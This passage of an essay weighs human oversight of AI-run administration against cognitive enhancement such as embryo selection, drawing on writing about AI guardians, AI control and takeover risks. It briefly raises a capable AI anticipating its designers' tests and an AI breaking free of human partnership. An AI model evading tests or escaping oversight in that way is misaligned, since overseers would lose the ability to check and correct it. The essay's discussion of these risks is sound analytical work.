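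Those experts have to keep practising. Bainbridge suggests letting operators run a plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or using simulators if that's impractical. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommends training people in general strategies rather than fixed responses. A pensions agency could similarly have staff process one district's claims without AI for a month each year. It would have reason to continue even if the system never failed. Bainbridge observes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least experience of running them.

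Whether people can take control back also depends on how the system is designed. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for the fault until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wants systems to fail obviously. If people have to monitor individual decisions, she thinks the computer should use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. In a competitive economy, companies would rarely design systems this way voluntarily, and Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps unless countries adopt them together.

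Skilled staff and understandable machines don't help much if nobody with authority wants to intervene. In the Robodebt scheme, people had to disprove their debts, and in a guardianship the person usually has to persuade a court to end it. A legislature could reverse this burden by making an AI system's powers expire after a few years unless legislators voted to renew them. The vote would be a formality if they relied on the system's own reports of how well it was working, so they would need auditors who had their own data and staff, and whose budget the agency using the AI couldn't cut.

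## How machine management and cognitive enhancement compare

Auditors can check an AI system only if they understand what it does. Advocates of cognitive enhancement want people to become more capable, and so able to understand more of what such systems do, while machine management works with people's existing abilities. The table compares the two approaches. Some cells contain several answers because enhancement methods differ from one another almost as much as they differ from AI.

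| Criterion | Machine management | Cognitive enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Software can reach millions of people within months | Hours for a stimulant, years for schooling, 25 to 30 years for embryo selection |
| Size of effect | Possibly very large gains in capability, with a risk to skill | About 1 to 5 IQ points per extra year of school, and perhaps 4 to 6 from choosing among ten embryos |
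| Consent | Adults can refuse, unless a government or employer imposes the system | Adults can refuse a drug, but embryos can't refuse anything |
| Reversibility | Easy at first, harder once skills fade and staff leave | A drug wears off, but a genetic choice lasts for life |
| Who holds power | Whoever controls the system | The enhanced people, and whoever controls access |
| Distribution | Benefits can spread cheaply while control stays with a few | Wide for schooling, probably narrow for embryo selection |
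| If the technology fails | People have whatever skills they kept up | Learning and genetic gains remain, but the effects of drugs and implants stop |

Machine management works faster and has a larger effect, but enhancement does better if the technology fails. Reversibility is harder to compare because it differs for individuals and societies. Anyone can cancel an AI adviser in its first year, but a country that has relied on one for decades may be unable to do without it. Embryo selection is permanent for the child, but the country can end the programme at any time and its institutions will work as before.

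### The wait for embryo selection

If a couple selects an embryo today, in October 2026, the child will be born in the middle of 2027. If she takes a degree and a doctorate, she might become a productive researcher between 2051 and 2056. Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced researchers to need years or decades to solve the alignment problem. If it took them ten to twenty years, they would finish between 2061 and 2076.

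AI has been advancing on a much shorter timescale. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time. The figure was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most METR's current tasks can reliably measure. That is at least eight doublings in about three years, while a child whose parents selected her embryo on the day of GPT-4's release would now be two years old.

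Nobody can extend that trend to 2051 with any confidence, and METR's tasks are much tidier than running a pension system. But today's embryos would grow up in time to shape how AI turns out only if its progress slowed enormously or governments stopped it.

Better schools could help a twelve-year-old who might become a researcher in 15 years. Methods that work on adults avoid that wait, but stimulants and further study have small effects, and nobody has shown that an implant can improve a healthy adult's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that biotechnology researchers have told them of promising near-term approaches, but the supplement doesn't describe any.

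More ambitious genetic methods would increase the gain without shortening the wait. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes *iterated embryo selection*, in which a laboratory runs many rounds of selection within one human generation. It also describes "spell-checking", which would remove the mutations that everyone carries. Such methods might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. They would also create gene combinations that no living person has, and a score based on living people might not predict their effects. Researchers would learn those effects only as the first children grew up.

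### Which would come first?

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), argued that AI would be easier to build than a greatly improved human brain. He compared improving the brain to enlarging a living bird in stages, without killing it, until it was as big and fast as a Boeing 747. He thought it would be easier to build the 747 and then have it upgrade the bird. The comparison is a little unfair to embryo selection, which chooses among embryos whose brains would have worked anyway, but so far he has been right that AI would advance faster.

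He still expects AI to advance faster than human enhancement, so he and Soares want to halt AI development first. They say that people who dislike human enhancement can support the halt and argue about enhancement afterwards.

In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom finds the opposite order more appealing, calling the enhancement of people's biological minds first perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence. He was judging which order would be best rather than most likely, and recent AI progress makes that order look much harder to achieve. He also regarded enhancement as an indirect route to superintelligent machines. If he is right, enhancement would postpone the decision about how much power to give machines and leave it to abler people.

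He gives a reason to doubt copying a person's brain into software, another route that starts from human minds. A crude copy would probably come before a faithful one, and the resulting mind would be distorted and only partly human. Even before that, the research would probably help engineers build AI modelled on the brain. Trying to keep people ahead of machines in this way could therefore speed up AI development.

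Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, consider both kinds of proposal. They look for ways to make every AI on Earth safe, since making one system safe doesn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. They doubt that an AI nanny is feasible because it would probably need a united world government, which they think is unlikely to form peacefully. They note that most ways of making people part of an AI system lag behind AI itself. They prefer organisations in which people and AI work together, and collections of narrow AI services that don't pursue goals of their own.

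Some of their account is out of date. They wrote before Anthropic existed and described Google as leading by a large margin, which it no longer does. They also wrote that few people argued for a global ban on AI, but Yudkowsky and Soares now want governments to shut down frontier development. Their doubts about coordination have held up better, since there is still no world government that could launch a nanny.

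### Enhancing people who haven't agreed

Enhancement can also be paternalistic. A government that secretly put a memory drug in the water supply to improve people's lives would meet all three of Dworkin's conditions.

Embryo selection is harder to classify. An embryo can't consent, but it makes no choices for anyone to interfere with. If the parents had picked another embryo, a different child would have been born, so the selected child can hardly say she would have been better off if they had. Editing an embryo's genes is more like treating someone without her consent, because it changes a child who would probably have existed anyway. In both cases, the child has to live with any side effects her parents didn't foresee.

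Parents also send children to school without their consent. Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, argues that education differs from biomedical enhancement because it works mostly through language. A teacher must be able to justify what she teaches, and a pupil may eventually come up with better arguments, whereas the recipient of a biomedical change cannot argue with it.

Sparrow's point is stronger for changes to motives than for changes to intelligence. A woman whose parents selected her for her reasoning ability can use it to conclude that they were wrong. If they had made her more trusting instead, she might find that conclusion harder to reach.

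Persson and Savulescu once wanted to make changes to motives compulsory. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes their 2008 view that any safe moral enhancement should be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water". They reasoned that those who most need it would be least inclined to take it. This isn't strictly paternalism, because the main aim was to protect everyone else from a few people with terrible weapons. (Fluoride is a better example of paternalism, since it protects the teeth of the person who drinks it.)

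Harris argues that Persson and Savulescu have since retreated from guaranteeing that nobody causes a catastrophe to merely improving people's motivation. In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (2017), they do call their proposal cautious. They accept that people could misuse moral enhancement, that it wouldn't be enough without moral education and better laws, and that it is too early to tell whether anyone will find a safe and effective method. But they don't rule out imposing it without informed consent, particularly on children, in whom they think it would probably work best. They add that ordinary upbringing already involves a great deal of coercion for the child's own good. Their position has moved from "should be compulsory" to "might be justified", a smaller retreat than Harris suggests.

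Giving up compulsion altogether would weaken their original argument. If 99% of people volunteered, but the remaining 1% included nearly everyone willing to release an engineered plague, the danger would hardly change. Volunteers might reduce it indirectly, for example by voting to spend more on vaccines.

Vojin Rakić would allow voluntary moral enhancement, but he objects that compulsory enhancement would deprive people of their collective capacity for morality. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* reports that he considers this loss a form of "ultimate harm", Persson and Savulescu's term for making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. This seems exaggerated, because people whom the state had made more sympathetic could still argue about justice and live worthwhile lives.

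A more practical worry is that nobody would notice if compulsory enhancement went wrong. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* cites Crutchfield's proposal to administer it covertly. The hormone oxytocin, for example, can increase trust and generosity, but Persson and Savulescu describe experiments in which people who had taken it were more willing to sacrifice someone of a different race than someone of their own race to save a group. If a government had secretly given people oxytocin because of early findings about trust and generosity, it might have made them more biased, and they wouldn't have known why.

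### Changing motives or blocking acts

Persson and Savulescu distinguish moral enhancement, which strengthens the wish to do right, from their God Machine, which removes the ability to do grave wrong. The machine blurs this distinction because it prevents crimes by changing people's decisions. The comparison is easier in the case of a man who wants to shoot his rival. Either a device jams his gun, or a drug makes him care about the rival's life.

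Persson and Savulescu argue that a drug that strengthens a man's moral motives need not make him less free. If causes determine every choice, the drug makes his moral reasons determine his choices more often, as they already do in naturally good people. If free choices have no determining causes, no drug can fully control them. Sparrow replies that freedom also depends on who has power over whom. If an official chose the man's new motives, they reflect the official's will, even if a naturally kind person has the same ones.

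Blocking the act makes mistakes easier to find than suppressing the man's anger with a drug. He knows that his gun jammed, and he can complain to a court, which might learn that he was defending himself. With the drug, there may be no incident to investigate. The drug could also affect far more of his life than one crime, since a man who can no longer get angry may let his employer cheat him.

On the other hand, somebody has to operate the device, watch everyone who owns a gun and decide when to intervene, whereas a man who has come to care about his rival doesn't need watching. If the device breaks, it can no longer stop a man who still wants to shoot his rival.

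Consent makes a large difference to whether changing a person's motives is better than blocking their actions. In *Reply to Commentaries*, Savulescu, Douglas and Persson suggest that moral enhancement most plausibly preserves autonomy when the person freely chooses it and it weakens a desire that was restricting her autonomy. A man who asks for help with his violent rages would meet both conditions. Sparrow accepts such cases, in which at worst an earlier self rules a later one. For someone who asks, changing the motive is probably better than living under guard. Without consent, changing the motive is usually worse than blocking the act, because it can remove the victim's wish to object.

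### Combining the two

An AI guardian could give enhancement time to work by holding back dangerous technology while abler people grew up. The 200 years in Goertzel's proposal would allow about seven generations of embryo selection. If each generation gained 4 to 6 IQ points and the gains added up, the average would rise by about 30 to 40 points. But the gains would probably shrink as selection used up the genetic differences that polygenic scores can detect.

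Much depends on how intelligent the guardian is. Turchin and colleagues describe guardians ranging from a surveillance network with little intelligence that only enforces a ban on self-improving AI to a superintelligent nanny. They point out that the superintelligent version poses the same control problem as any other very powerful AI. Building it safely would therefore require solving that problem before the people meant to solve it are born.

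It makes more sense to pair enhancement with the surveillance network, but the network would need an authority able to enforce the ban everywhere. Turchin and colleagues think this authority would amount to a world government built to contain AI. It would have to last about 30 years, through at least seven American presidential elections, for the first selected children to become researchers. They also warn that if one country tried to impose a powerful AI on the rest of the world, its rivals might attack before the AI was finished.

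AI could also speed up research on enhancement, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using systems built specifically for biotechnology. Suppose a much better way of scoring embryos would take ten years to develop, and a child then needs 27 years to become a researcher. If AI made the development ten times as fast, the total would fall only from 37 years to 28, because AI can't shorten the time the child needs to grow up. A treatment for adults that needed ten years of research and five of safety trials would arrive in six years instead of fifteen, even if the trials took just as long. AI would therefore help most with treatments for adults, where researchers have made the least progress so far.

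The third combination connects people's brains directly to AI. Turchin and colleagues suggest that an AI built around a person would have no separate goals to align, because the person and the machine would be one agent. They add that everyone else would then depend on that person's ethics.

Such a partnership might not last. Turchin and colleagues cite Bostrom's worry about a "second transition", in which a more powerful AI appears inside the system and can work without the people. Suppose a woman does half of a task in 30 minutes, and her AI then does the other half in 30 minutes. If the AI becomes a hundred times as fast, the task still takes about half an hour, because she is no faster than before. A rival whose AI could do both halves would finish in under a minute. Turchin and colleagues conclude that any system of this kind would need AI police to prevent the second transition, so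 people connected to AI would still need a guardian.

### Could enhanced people stay in charge?

Greater intelligence helps little with routine supervision. If a caseworker can properly check a pension decision in ten minutes, she can check about 10,000 a year. A system that makes ten million decisions a year needs 1,000 caseworkers to check them all. Enhancement that made them 20% faster would reduce the number needed to about 830, but a government could add the same capacity by hiring 200 more.

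Cognitive enhancement could help more with decisions that ordinary people can't follow, at least if the gap isn't too wide. Goertzel imagined an AI nanny about as far above people as people are above apes. A small enhancement might not help people supervise such a system, just as a slightly cleverer chimpanzee would be no better at supervising a bank. Supervisors also have to know when they don't understand, and even clever people can get this wrong. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter opens with the warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it.

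Yudkowsky and Soares give enhanced people a more realistic job, which is to design the machine before anyone switches it on. These researchers would have years to think and wouldn't need to match the machine's intelligence, just as an engineer can tell whether a crane is safe without being able to lift what it lifts. But unlike a crane, a very capable AI might work out which tests its designers would think of.

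Even if enhanced people could control such a machine, somebody would have to choose them, and the researchers might try to seize power. Turchin and colleagues mention a more extreme possibility, an "AI king", a copy of one person's mind that would run at high speed, govern the world and stop anyone from building other AIs. They admit the idea would be controversial. For everyone else, living under this enhanced person would be much like living under an AI guardian.

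Unequal access could produce a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a tenth of families can afford embryo selection and their children gain 5.7 IQ points, the optimistic estimate for choosing among ten embryos. If the groups were otherwise alike, that tenth would supply about a quarter of the people with an IQ above 145. If their descendants had children only with one another and gained another 5.7 points in each of the next two generations, their share would reach roughly 70%. AI advice could spread more evenly, because serving another user costs little, but the company that supplies it could gain power over all its users.

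If everyone had access, cognitive enhancement could strengthen self-government, since more voters would be able to follow a budget or question an expert. It wouldn't restore the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' work has little reason to listen to them, even if they are slightly more intelligent. A government could pay for embryo selection, as it already pays for schools, so that poorer families had access too. But officials would then have to choose which genetic scores to fund, and so decide which abilities the next generation ought to have.
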